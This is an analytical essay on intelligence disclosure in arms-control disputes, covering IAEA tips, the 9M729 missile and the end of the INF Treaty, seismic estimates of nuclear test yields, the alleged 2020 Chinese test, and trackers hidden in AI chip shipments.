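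A biased supplier of intelligence can still give inspectors a true tip. The bias affects which countries the inspectors investigate, but the samples they collect themselves limit how far it can distort their findings about each one. Inspectors could reduce the bias by buying commercial satellite images and seeking information from rival governments, as the UN commission tried to do with its French and Russian aircraft. That would help less with documents and informants, because rival governments cannot easily provide equivalents.

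Russia proposed a more drastic remedy in October 2014, when its governor on the IAEA board, Grigory Berdennikov, said the agency should disclose the origin of any information that did not come from its own inspections and defend that information's credibility openly before the board. He argued that every accused state should be able to defend itself in public. Jenkins, who quotes the speech, thinks the agency will lose its reputation for impartiality if it ignores such complaints. But requiring the IAEA to reveal its sources would end most intelligence sharing, because the accused state would learn exactly what the supplier wanted to hide.

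Two former IAEA officials, Tariq Rauf and Robert Kelley, suggested a procedure closer to those in the treaties on chemical weapons and nuclear tests. The accusing government would present its case to a council of member states, and the accused would answer. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Under the nuclear test ban treaty, which is not in force, at least 30 of the 51 council members would have to approve an inspection. These rules give the accused a hearing without necessarily revealing the source. Nobody knows how well they would work, because no government has ever requested such an inspection under the chemical weapons treaty.

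Rauf and Kelley also warned that the IAEA should not become a "feedback loop" that tells intelligence agencies whether their information is accurate. This is difficult to avoid. If inspectors follow a tip to a building and report finding uranium, the service that supplied the tip learns that its source was right. If they report finding nothing, the service learns that the source may be wrong or that someone may have moved the material. The IAEA could keep its findings from the service only by also keeping them from its own board, where the service's government usually has a seat.

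## The Russian missile 9M729 and the end of the INF Treaty

When the United States accused Russia of breaking the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, no neutral body like the IAEA could examine the evidence. The treaty's inspections had stopped in 2001 because its negotiators expected every banned missile to be gone by then, according to Dutch ministers' answers in the *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2019) of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament. American and Russian delegates could still meet in a private commission, much like the one for the strategic arms agreements.

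Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in December 1987. It banned ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. Ships and aircraft could still carry missiles of that range. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed more than 2,600 missiles under the treaty.

The treaty text in the Los Angeles Times (1987) forbids producing, flight-testing or deploying such missiles. Article VII defines a cruise missile's range as the greatest distance it can fly before its fuel runs out, regardless of how far it has flown in tests. The definitions published by the Reagan Library (1987) cover both fixed and mobile launchers on land. A navy that wanted to test a long-range missile from a fixed launcher on land therefore needed an exception, which the treaty provided.

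### What Washington said, 2013 to 2017

American officials first raised the missile with Moscow in 2013, according to SIPRI's *Russian and US policies on the INF Treaty endanger arms control*. They went public in July 2014, in a report on treaty compliance. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* notes that the report identified the weapon only as a ground-launched cruise missile with a range of 500 to 5,500 km. This description added little to the treaty's own definition of a banned missile.

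Outsiders guessed that the Americans meant the Iskander-K, a cruise missile fired from a Russian army truck. In December 2014 Rose Gottemoeller, an under secretary of state, ruled out the Iskander-K and said the missile in question was still in development. Jeffrey Lewis of the Middlebury Institute learned the missile's Russian name, 9M729, from a leak and discussed it in Arms Control Wonk (2015). The US government did not use the name publicly for another two years.

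In the meantime, experts had few details by which to judge the charge. After an American newspaper reported in February 2017 that Russia had deployed the missile, The Moscow Times (2017) asked two Russian specialists about it. Petr Topychkanov declined to comment on part of the report because he thought speculation was not a solid basis for discussing violations. Pavel Podvig said arms control treaties are technical documents, so it was hard to draw conclusions without concrete details. In March, General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, confirmed the deployment.

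Christopher Ford of the National Security Council finally named the missile on 29 November 2017, according to CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty*. By then the Americans said they had privately given Russia the missile's test history, test coordinates and details of Russian efforts to disguise the programme. So Moscow knew far more about the American case than the public in any NATO country did.

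### Two tests that could each be legal

A year later Daniel Coats, the director of national intelligence, gave reporters the fullest public account of the charge. According to *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, Russia probably began developing the missile by the mid-2000s and finished a full programme of flight tests by 2015. It first fired the missile from a fixed launcher to distances "well over" 500 km, then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 km.

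Either test could have been legal on its own. The treaty allowed a long flight from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft, and a short flight from a truck if the missile could not reach 500 km.

If Russia used the same type of missile in both tests, neither excuse works. The truck launch shows that Russia meant to base the missile on land, so the exception for naval and air-launched missiles did not cover the long flight. Since the long flight showed that the missile could fly more than 500 km, firing it from a truck was illegal, however short the flight.

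Coats did not say how the Americans knew that the missiles were the same. Russia had a sea-launched missile, the Kalibr, that it could legally fire a long way from a fixed launcher. Lewis had argued in 2015 that the 9M729 and the land-attack Kalibr probably looked identical from the outside. If he was right, a photograph of each launch would not prove that the missiles were the same, because Russia could say that the long flight was a Kalibr and the short one was a different missile.

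The Diplomat (2018) suggested that proving the match would presumably require advanced methods such as intercepting telemetry. It added that the need to protect sources and methods probably explained the earlier silence. In The Insider, the analyst Hoffmann says that American statements point to satellite images and telemetry, but that nobody can verify the test claims from unclassified data.

Coats also left out the number and dates of the flights, the exact distances the missiles flew and the launch sites. A later American compliance report, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns*, cited Russia's secrecy and its failure to explain the tests as "important context". Both are reasons for suspicion, but a government may also keep quiet about a legal missile.

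### Russia's replies

Russia denied the charge and asked for more evidence. Coats said Russia wanted to find out how the United States had detected the violation. He may be right, but an innocent government would have asked for the same details. In late 2018 Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov was still saying that Russia had seen no definitive proof.

The missile's name was the one detail that clearly changed Russia's position. Until 2017 Russia told the Americans that the missile did not exist, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2018). After Ford named it, Russia accepted that it existed but said its range was legal. The name had been on the internet since 2015, so confirming it probably gave away little. But the confirmation also showed Moscow which missile it had to account for in public.

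On 23 January 2019 Russian officials invited the press to an exhibition centre near Moscow and displayed a launch canister and a launcher, but not the missile. CSIS's *9M729 (SSC-8)* records that General Matveevsky, the head of Russia's missile and artillery forces, presented this as "increased transparency". He described the 9M729 as a version of the older 9M728 with a larger warhead and better guidance. He said it was 53 cm longer but had nearly the same engine and fuel tank, and gave its range as 480 km, 10 km less than the older missile's.

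The closed canister showed visitors roughly how long the missile was but not how much fuel it held, and their only information about the fuel came from a Russian diagram.

Matveevsky also said every surface-to-surface missile tested at the site between 2008 and 2014 had flown less than the treaty limit. This contradicts Coats, unless the general excluded naval missiles, which did not appear in the table he showed. One slide gave the coordinates of a launch site on the Kapustin Yar test range in southern Russia. These were probably the coordinates the Americans had supplied in private.

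The Americans could have replied by publishing the date and distance of one long flight from that site. Coats said the United States had already given Russia detailed information about these flights, so Moscow would have learned little, but other countries would have learned how closely the United States could follow a cruise missile test. The War Zone warned that Russia could more easily blame the United States for the treaty's collapse if Washington declassified nothing.

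Russia also accused the United States of breaking the treaty with rocket boosters, drones and a missile defence base in Romania. The base used a land version of the Mk 41 launcher, which American warships use to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. *A Russian View* (2019) sets out the argument that the Romanian launcher could therefore fire a missile with a range of 2,500 km from land. According to Russia Matters, the Americans answered that the launcher could not do so without changes, including new software.

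Russia needed no secret source for its charge about the launcher, because the location of the base and the missiles the naval version could fire were public knowledge. The two sides disagreed about what the land version could do, and an inspection might have helped to settle that. The launcher's existence did not refute the charge about the 9M729, since both countries could have been in violation.

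### How the allies came to agree

Accounts differ on when the United States told its allies. SIPRI says 2015, but Dutch ministers wrote that they and other NATO members had been pressing Russia since 2013. The allies were cautious in public for years. At their July 2018 summit, NATO leaders said only that a violation was the most plausible explanation, given that Russia had offered no credible answer.

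President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty. On 27 November Coats said he would brief NATO defence and intelligence officials in Brussels that week, according to AFP's *US intel chief to brief NATO on US withdrawal from INF treaty* (2018). Unlike the Cuban briefings of 1962, this one came more than four years after the public accusation.

On the same day, the Dutch foreign and defence ministers told their parliament that the Netherlands could "independently" confirm that Russia had developed the 9M729, with a range above 500 km, and was bringing it into service. They did not say how they knew. In January, in answer to written questions from members of parliament, they said the confirmation rested on the country's own intelligence and on intelligence from partners. They would not say what kind of intelligence they had, how many missiles Russia had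 or where it kept them. They said the missile's range was "substantially" more than 500 km but would not give a figure.

Outsiders cannot tell how independent the Dutch finding was. It was independent confirmation if the Dutch services supplied the evidence that the two tests used the same missile, but it added much less if they supplied only a photograph of a launcher and relied on American telemetry for the rest. Still, the Dutch government had little reason to exaggerate the violation, because it wanted to keep the treaty and had promised its parliament to work to do so.

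Dutch politicians accepted the finding without seeing the evidence. In a committee debate two days after the letter, Raymond de Roon of the right-wing PVV refused to blame Russia for a recent clash with Ukrainian ships until someone had investigated it, but he said it was "clear" that Russia had broken the missile treaty, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een algemeen overleg* (2019). He also argued that the Americans wanted such missiles for a confrontation with China. Koopmans of the governing VVD called the violation serious but said that leaving the treaty was the wrong response.

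On 4 December the foreign ministers of all 29 NATO members declared that Russia had developed and fielded a missile system "which violates the INF Treaty". The same day Secretary of State Mike Pompeo gave Russia 60 days to comply and said the United States would not test or deploy missiles of its own in that time, RFE/RL reported.

The classified briefings probably helped bring about this agreement, since some allies had been unwilling to go so far in July. But Trump had since decided to leave the treaty, and European governments had to choose between backing him and letting Russia exploit an open split. Agreeing on the violation also let them blame Moscow for the treaty's end. The declaration is good evidence that no ally was willing to dispute the American finding in public, but weaker evidence that all 29 governments had tested it.

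### Could earlier disclosure have saved the treaty?

The case for earlier disclosure is that Russia could have given up the missile more easily in December 2014, when it was still in development and the army had not yet trained crews or received launchers. By late 2018, according to Coats, Russia had several battalions equipped with it. If NATO had reached its joint finding in 2014, Russia would have faced united pressure four years earlier.

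Publishing the test data would not have changed the mind of a government that wanted to be rid of the treaty. Russia already knew how far its own missile could fly, and it had received the coordinates and test history in private. The Dutch ministers noted that President Vladimir Putin had called the treaty outdated in 2007. Shortly before that, his defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, had called it Russia's greatest military mistake. Both men spoke years before the United States accused Russia of a violation.

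Publicity could still have made cheating more damaging to Russia by turning other governments against it. The events of December 2018 are a poor test of this because Trump had already announced that he was leaving the INF Treaty, which gave Russia less reason to make concessions. Russia did not comply within 60 days, and NATO's *Statement on Russia's failure to comply with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (2019) repeated the charge on 1 February. The Soviet Union had given up the Krasnoyarsk radar when the United States was withholding another treaty that Moscow wanted. By contrast, the main reward for giving up the 9M729 in 2018 was the survival of a treaty that Russian leaders had long disliked.

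The United States left the treaty in August 2019. Russia then said it would not be the first to deploy intermediate-range missiles, although Western governments said it had already deployed the 9M729. In October 2020, Russia proposed that both sides refrain from deploying them. Andrey Baklitskiy, an arms control specialist, told The Moscow Times (2025) that this was a concrete proposal and an invitation to talk. Podvig's further claim, that serious talks might have averted the war in Ukraine, is much harder to support. The offer suggests that Russia would have bargained over the missile, but not that public evidence alone would have made Russia give it up.

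Earlier disclosure would probably have persuaded the allies sooner and made the Russian denials less useful, but it probably would not have saved the treaty.

### Debris in Ukraine

On 4 August 2025 Russia said it would no longer limit where it deployed missiles of the kind the INF Treaty had banned. Less than three weeks later it began firing the 9M729 at Ukraine, according to a senior Ukrainian official quoted in Reuters' *Exclusive-Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025). Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, confirmed that Russia had used the missile but gave no dates or other details.

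Reuters examined pictures of debris from Lapaiivka, a village near Lviv where a missile hit a home on 5 October 2025. Two of the fragments were marked 9M729. Lewis studied the pictures with other analysts and found that a tube, the engine and its panels matched what he expected of the 9M729. In late February 2026 The Jerusalem Post carried a second Reuters report, based on ten images from Ukrainian law enforcement sources, who said the fragments came from four regions of western Ukraine. Analysts at Janes, a defence intelligence company, thought it highly likely that these fragments came from the 9M729.

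| Claim | Support | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Russia has fired the 9M729 at Ukraine | Markings, Lewis's analysis and the Janes assessment | Ukrainian officials supplied the later images, and Reuters could not verify where or when anyone took them |
| 23 launches from August to October 2025, and two in 2022 | One senior Ukrainian official | No published list of launches |
| One missile flew more than 1,200 km on 5 October 2025 | A military source and Ukraine's General Prosecutor's Office | No published radar track |
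| At least four launches on 17 February 2026 | One law enforcement source | No second source |

The first claim is well supported. Ukraine had a motive to exaggerate, since it was asking Washington for Tomahawks at the time, and markings are easy to fake. But an engine and panels that convinced two separate groups of specialists would be much harder to fake. The markings still matter because the 9M729 resembles other Russian cruise missiles. A Reuters reporter saw one marked fragment in person, though a Ukrainian official asked the reporter not to photograph it for publication. Russia's defence ministry did not respond to Reuters.

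The missile probably flew farther than the INF Treaty's 500 km limit, even if the figure of 1,200 km is wrong. Reuters put Lapaiivka more than 600 km from Russian territory, so a missile launched from land could have stayed under the limit only if Russia had fired it from somewhere closer, such as Belarus.

If the prosecutors' figure is right, it also casts doubt on the diagram of January 2019. A cruise missile burns fuel at a fairly steady rate, so flying 1,200 km takes about two and a half times as much fuel as flying the 480 km that Matveevsky declared. But he had said the 9M729's fuel tank was almost the same as the older missile's. Either the diagram was misleading, both missiles could always fly much further than Russia admitted, or engineers changed the 9M729 later.

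The debris cannot prove the original charge by itself, because Russia may have given the missile a longer range after August 2019, when no treaty prohibited it. A fuel tank from a missile built before then would be much better evidence, because investigators could measure it and estimate how far the missile could have flown while the treaty was in force. One of the published fragments has a serial number, 0274, but the number does not show when the factory made the fragment.

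## Nuclear tests: secret evidence against a public seismic record

Outsiders could not examine a piece of the 9M729 missile until 2025. An underground nuclear explosion is harder to hide because it sends waves through the Earth that foreign governments and universities record on their own instruments. The accusing government may still have secret evidence, but seismologists elsewhere can check at least part of its case.

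### A Soviet test measured with a Nevada formula

In July 1974 Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries said they had kept to the limit since 31 March 1976, although the US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990. American estimates soon put several Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration complained in private, and the Soviet government rejected the complaints. In 1984 Reagan's report to Congress, which also covered the Krasnoyarsk radar and yellow rain, called the tests a "likely violation".

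Seismologists estimate a test's yield in two steps. They first average readings from many stations to get a magnitude, usually from P waves, which compress the rock as they pass, much as sound compresses air. Then they convert the magnitude into a yield, using a formula based on earlier explosions of known size. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give one formula for the American test site in Nevada and another for Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan:

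Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 × log(yield in kilotons)

Semipalatinsk: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log(yield in kilotons)

The logarithm of 150 is about 2.18, so a Soviet test at the 150-kiloton limit has a magnitude of about 6.08. An analyst who puts 6.08 into the Nevada formula gets about 465 kilotons. A Soviet test that complied with the treaty could therefore appear to be about three times the limit.

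The formulas differ because of the rock under the two sites. The upper mantle beneath Nevada is unusually hot and weakens P waves. The rock beneath Semipalatinsk absorbs much less of them, so the same explosion there produces a stronger signal abroad. American officials had seen this effect in one of their own tests. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion on an Alaskan island in 1965.

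In 1977 the US government agreed to subtract something from Soviet magnitudes before converting them. It chose 0.2, although seismologists had already presented evidence that the right figure for Semipalatinsk was at least 0.40, as Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, point out. The choice had a large effect on the estimate for a legal 150-kiloton test:

| Amount subtracted from the magnitude of 6.08 | Yield from the Nevada formula |
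|---|---|
| Nothing | About 465 kilotons |
| 0.2, the official correction | About 265 kilotons |
| 0.4 | About 150 kilotons |

With the official correction, a legal test still looked like a serious violation. The Air Force's scientific advisers had recommended the low figure to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. That precaution was reasonable for military planners, who wanted to know the worst case, but it made the figure a poor basis for accusing the Soviet Union of a violation.

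### Checking the government's arithmetic

The government classified the constants in its formula, but outsiders could fit their own formula because they had magnitudes from stations around the world and the government had published the yields of enough Nevada tests.

Seismologists could also estimate the yields of Soviet tests from Rayleigh waves, which travel along the Earth's surface. The long, slow ones they use for this are hardly affected by the hot rock under Nevada. Evernden and Marsh compared yields from P waves and Rayleigh waves for 33 Soviet explosions. With the uncorrected Nevada formula, the P-wave yields were three to four times as large. When they subtracted 0.45 from the P-wave magnitudes for Semipalatinsk, the two methods agreed. A third method, based on how long P waves took to arrive, also gave a correction of 0.45.

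The accusers had some evidence. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* complained that the Carter administration had used the correction to make violations disappear, and that within a year the Soviets were testing at levels that again looked like twice the limit. The maximum magnitude did rise, from 5.8 just after the limit took effect to 6.2 some years later. But by the Semipalatinsk formula 5.8 is only about 63 kilotons, so the Soviets could conduct much larger tests without violating the treaty.

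Even with a correction of 0.45, five large tests came out at 155 to 195 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh thought that small errors in the formula or differences in the rock probably explained the excess, and doubted that the Soviets would gain anything by testing at 175 kilotons instead of 150. Two other seismologists, Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes, concluded that the seven largest Soviet tests from 1976 to 1982 were nearly identical and close to 150 kilotons, while people who alleged cheating claimed yields of 260 to 800 kilotons, according to the Geophysical Institute in Alaska. The seismic evidence could not rule out a slight excess, and the treaty allowed for one or two slight, accidental breaches a year.

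American intelligence about Soviet warheads was also evidence against the official correction. According to leaked intelligence estimates that Evernden and Marsh cite, several Soviet missiles deployed in the mid-1970s carried warheads of 300 to 600 kilotons. With a correction of 0.2, the seismic record showed almost no Soviet tests of that size before the limit took effect, but it showed five at 600 to 800 kilotons, yields with no known purpose. With a correction of 0.35, the estimated yields of those five tests fell to between 400 and 500 kilotons, which matched the warheads. This argument assumes that the Soviets tested the warheads at full power.

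Some officials also misused the uncertainty in the estimates. The government described its method as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of its estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine put the chance of a 300-kiloton test looking legal at less than 1 in 40, and it was just as likely to look like 600, so a government planning to cheat could not count on the error to make its tests look smaller.

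The agencies with access to the secret evidence disagreed too. Hafemeister (2005) writes in *Presidential Report to the Congress* that an interagency committee split three to three in 1987, when he was the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing. The arms control agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Office of the Secretary of Defense thought it likely that the Soviets had broken the limit. The State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA did not. Reagan sided with the accusers. Hafemeister believes the process was political, a way to resist Mikhail Gorbachev's call for a complete test ban, and van der Vink and Paine make a similar argument. Hafemeister, van der Vink and Paine all favoured further limits on testing, but the CIA's vote is harder to attribute to sympathy for a test ban.

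### Measuring each other's explosions in 1988

Reagan wanted the two countries to measure yields at the test site with a technique called CORRTEX. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and instruments record how fast the cable shortens. A larger explosion produces a faster shock wave.

In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. The Nevada results embarrassed the Americans. CORRTEX measured the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, while Soviet seismologists estimated 140 from distant stations. The State Department insisted that the test was legal, although it would have been a likely violation by the standard the department had applied to Soviet tests.

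At Semipalatinsk, the Americans measured the yield of a Soviet explosion themselves. Two years later, the first Bush administration dropped the charge of likely violations and said only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had been too large. Hafemeister says the measurements made this change politically possible, although he thinks the seismic evidence should have been enough.

The United States still kept some of the data secret. The Soviet Union had given it the yields of five past tests and agreed that it could publish them along with the result of the joint experiment, but Washington refused. It could hardly have been protecting a source, since the Soviets had supplied the figures. Outsiders obtained yields anyway in 1989, when a Soviet journal published a list. A seismic station in Norway had recorded waves travelling through the Earth's crust from four of the listed explosions,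 and its readings matched the published yields to within about 30 per cent.

### The shock under the Kara Sea

A much smaller event caused a false alarm in August 1997. Stations in northern Europe picked up a weak shock near Novaya Zemlya, the Russian test site in the Arctic. American intelligence had recently seen activity at the site, and officials told reporters that the shock might have been an explosion.

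Seismologists outside the government used recordings from the same region to place the shock under the Kara Sea, more than 100 km from the test site. They also compared its P waves with its S waves, which shake the ground from side to side. An explosion pushes outward in every direction and makes mostly P waves, whereas an earthquake makes strong S waves because two blocks of rock slide past each other. The Kara Sea recordings looked like those of an earthquake, and a smaller shock followed a few hours later, as often happens after an earthquake. That autumn a panel advising the CIA concluded that the event had not been a nuclear test.

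The satellite evidence probably made the mistake more likely. Activity at a test site is suspicious if the ground shakes there on the same day, but Russia also used Novaya Zemlya for experiments that produced no nuclear explosion. The activity and the shock were unrelated, and anyone with the seismic recordings could find that out without seeing the satellite pictures.

### What the test ban treaty accepts as evidence

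The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans nuclear explosions of any size. Its organisation, the CTBTO, runs a network of stations that monitor for explosions underground, underwater and in the air, and sample the air for radioactive material. In 2026, 307 of the 337 planned facilities were certified. Member states receive the data, so an accused government can study the same recordings as its accuser.

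Under Article IV, a government can request an on-site inspection based on the network's data, its own national technical means, or both. It must have gathered its own information in line with generally recognised principles of international law. The article allows "technical information", such as satellite pictures or readings from a national seismic station, but has no provision for an informant's report. It also leaves unclear whether an intercept counts, and how the council that votes on inspections should judge data it cannot authenticate.

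The requesting government must also hand over all the data on which it bases the request. It can leave out its most sensitive material, but then it must persuade 30 of the council's 51 members with the rest. Inspectors at the site could look for radioactive traces, which would show that an explosion was nuclear. Seismic waves cannot show this, because a chemical explosion of the same strength shakes the ground in much the same way.

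The treaty takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine of them, including the United States and China, have not. Until it takes effect, a government that suspects a test can cite the network's recordings but cannot demand an inspection.

### From "probably" to a date

The American accusations that began in 2019 came with very little evidence at first. In May of that year the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not keeping to a standard of zero nuclear yield. When pressed for details, he said that Russia was able to carry out tests that would break this standard. His agency later said that Russia had carried out such tests, but gave no dates. In August the State Department reported that China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018", but did not conclude that China had broken the treaty,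 according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. Some experiments with nuclear weapon materials are legal because they do not start a self-sustaining chain reaction.

President Trump repeated the charge against both countries in a television interview in November 2025, but gave no details that a seismologist could check. He said they tested so deep underground that people felt only "a little bit of a vibration".

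On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, finally gave a date when he told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had also prepared for tests with "designated yields in the hundreds of tons" and had used "decoupling" to hide what it was doing. In a decoupled test, engineers set off the bomb in a large underground cavity, which lowers the pressure on the surrounding rock, so weaker waves reach the seismic stations.

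Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, replied the same day that its network had not detected anything consistent with a nuclear weapon test at that time. On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said at the Hudson Institute in Washington that station PS23 in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 explosion at Lop Nur, China's test site. *Mysterious 2020 explosion in China had hallmarks of nuclear test* (Hagstrom, 2026) reports that he had since looked at "additional data" and saw very little chance that it was anything but an explosion. He also ruled out a mining blast or an earthquake.

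Naming PS23 revealed almost nothing about U.S. intelligence sources, since the station belongs to the international network. DiNanno's remark about designated yields may have revealed more. A seismometer can't measure the yield a weapons designer intends, so the claim must come from another source or from an inference about the preparations. If the figure was right, Chinese officials could try to find the source by asking who had known it.

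### Two very small events

The CTBTO (2026) published a further statement from Floyd on the day Yeaw spoke. It said the network had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at 9:18 Universal Time on 22 June 2020. The network could identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were "far below that level". Floyd said nobody could determine their cause with confidence from this data alone.

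Yeaw admitted that he could not tell the size of the explosion from the seismic data, Jewish World Review reports. The Semipalatinsk formula gives a rough range. If engineers had packed the explosive tightly in hard rock, a magnitude of 2.75 would mean a yield of only about 5 tonnes. Khalturin and colleagues put a fully decoupled explosion of about 5 kilotons, set off in a cavity, at a magnitude between 3 and 3.5. The formula gives about 5 for the same explosion in solid rock, so a cavity can lower the magnitude by roughly 1.5 to 2 units. Adding those units back to 2.75 and applying the formula gives a yield of between 500 and 2,500 tonnes.

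A mining company could produce the same magnitude. Khalturin and colleagues found that ordinary mining and construction blasts also register 1.5 to 2 magnitude units below the strongest possible signal, partly because engineers fire many small charges in sequence. By their figures, a commercial blast of roughly 300 to 1,400 tonnes would register about 2.75. They estimated that the United States, Russia, China and many other countries together set off thousands of blasts of 100 to 1,000 tons every year. All these calculations are rough, because the formulas are based on explosions in other places, most of them larger.

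The magnitude neither supports the accusation nor counts against it. Seismologists would need to tell from the shape of the waves whether the source was an explosion, as they did in 1997, but two faint signals 12 seconds apart give them little evidence. The locations are also uncertain. The coordinates in Floyd's statement put the two events about 60 km apart, but if only one station recorded them clearly, either position could be wrong by tens of kilometres.

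CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* reports an independent check of the claim, in which satellite images neither supported nor disproved it. Several geological databases showed no seismic event at the site that day, and the only one nearby was a magnitude 4.1 shock about 200 km away. The lack of a recorded event at the site is weak evidence for China, because public catalogues often leave out events as small as the two that Floyd described.

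On 11 February China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, cited Floyd's first statement to rebut the accusation, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). But the monitoring network can identify explosions only from about 500 tonnes upwards, so it cannot rule out a smaller or muffled one. After Yeaw's speech, the Chinese embassy in Washington called the claim "entirely unfounded" and said that the United States wanted an excuse to resume its own tests, according to the National Herald's *US official alleges covert Chinese nuclear test in 2020*. That suspicion was plausible, since Trump had said in November that the United States was going to test too, but it does not show that the accusation was false.

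No other government or intelligence service had confirmed the test by 17 February, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish research institute PISM. On the public record, the American claim is possible but unproven. In the 1980s outsiders could show that an official calculation was wrong because the explosions were enormous and hundreds of stations had recorded them. The 2026 accusation depended on Yeaw's "additional data", which outsiders had no way to test.

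### Private talks and an explosion in a tunnel

American officials also quietly discussed China's growing arsenal with Beijing amid doubts about its compliance with the test ban, according to a September *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). These talks came after the public accusation, whereas the Carter administration had started with private complaints.

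On 30 September, the US agency that maintains American nuclear weapons set off chemical explosives underground to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests, according to *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (The Straits Times, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) explains that the explosion imitated a decoupled, or muffled, nuclear test of the kind China is accused of hiding. Because the explosion's size and position are known, recordings of it would help seismologists interpret faint signals, much as the 1988 experiment helped with large ones. If the agency published the recordings, outside researchers could compare them with those from PS23, although the rock under Lop Nur is different.

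Visits to the test sites might settle more of the dispute. American and Chinese officials have informally discussed letting each other visit nuclear facilities, according to Scripps News' *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (6 October 2026). One source said the Chinese had raised the idea first. The two sides talked about weapons laboratories, and the United States was open to discussing test sites too. A guided tour of Lop Nur would probably prove little about an explosion six years earlier. Inspectors who could choose where to drill might find a cavity and radioactive debris, but the United States might have to reveal more of its "additional data" to tell them where to look.

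## Tracking AI chips: what governments have disclosed and withheld

No public network tracks AI chips, the processors built for training or running large AI models, in the way that one monitors nuclear tests. The chips travel inside ordinary-looking servers that change hands several times. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China to slow its military modernisation. Moving chips to a buyer or country that these rules forbid is called chip diversion.

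Smuggling AI chips to China breaks American law, but China never signed a treaty promising not to buy them, so the United States cannot accuse it of violating one. American officials mostly need to convince judges, Congress and the governments of countries on the smuggling routes, such as Malaysia and Singapore.

### Trackers in the packaging

In August 2025 Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of servers they thought likely to end up in China. The full story, which The Citizen carries as *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, relies on seven unnamed people: two with direct knowledge of the practice and five others in the server trade who knew about it.

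People in the trade said the trackers were usually in the packaging of servers from manufacturers such as Dell and Super Micro. Two described a 2024 shipment of Dell servers with large trackers on the boxes, smaller ones inside the packaging and others in the servers. Another person had seen pictures and videos of resellers removing trackers, some about the size of a smartphone. They did not know who had installed the devices or where along the route this happened.

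The Federal Bureau of Investigation and Homeland Security Investigations declined to comment on Reuters' report that the US government had placed trackers in AI chip shipments, and the Commerce Department, which enforces the export rules, did not reply. Dell said it was not aware of any such government programme. Super Micro said it did not disclose its security practices. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips in question, said, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products," according to The Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025). Nvidia's denial is compatible with the report, because other companies build the servers and Reuters' sources attributed the trackers to the government.

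The method dates back to at least 1985, when customs agents with a search warrant intercepted a crate from Hughes Aircraft at a Houston airport and put a tracking device in it, according to a court decision that Reuters reviewed. Fortune (2025) notes that its use on semiconductors is fairly recent. Agents sometimes need only administrative approval to install a tracker, but one source said that a judge's warrant makes it easier to use the results in a criminal trial.

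### What a smuggler gains by knowing

Some suspected smugglers were already looking for trackers. Earlier that August, prosecutors in Los Angeles filed an affidavit against two people accused of shipping chips to China. It quotes a text message to one of them, Shiwei Yang, about servers containing Nvidia's H200 chips: "Pay attention to see if there is a tracker on it." Two resellers in China told Reuters that they regularly searched diverted servers for trackers. Experienced smugglers therefore probably learned little from the story, although it may have warned newcomers.

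Disclosing trackers makes them less useful, but it rarely does as much damage as publishing an intercept. Libya only had to stop using one cipher, whereas a smuggler has to search every server he handles and can never be sure he has found every tracker.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 5 per cent of shipments carry a tracker and a smuggler moves ten shipments. If he never looks, the chance that at least one of them has a working tracker is

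1 − 0.95¹⁰ = about 40 per cent

If he searches them all and finds 60 per cent of the trackers, 2 per cent of his shipments still carry one, and the chance falls to

1 − 0.98¹⁰ = about 18 per cent

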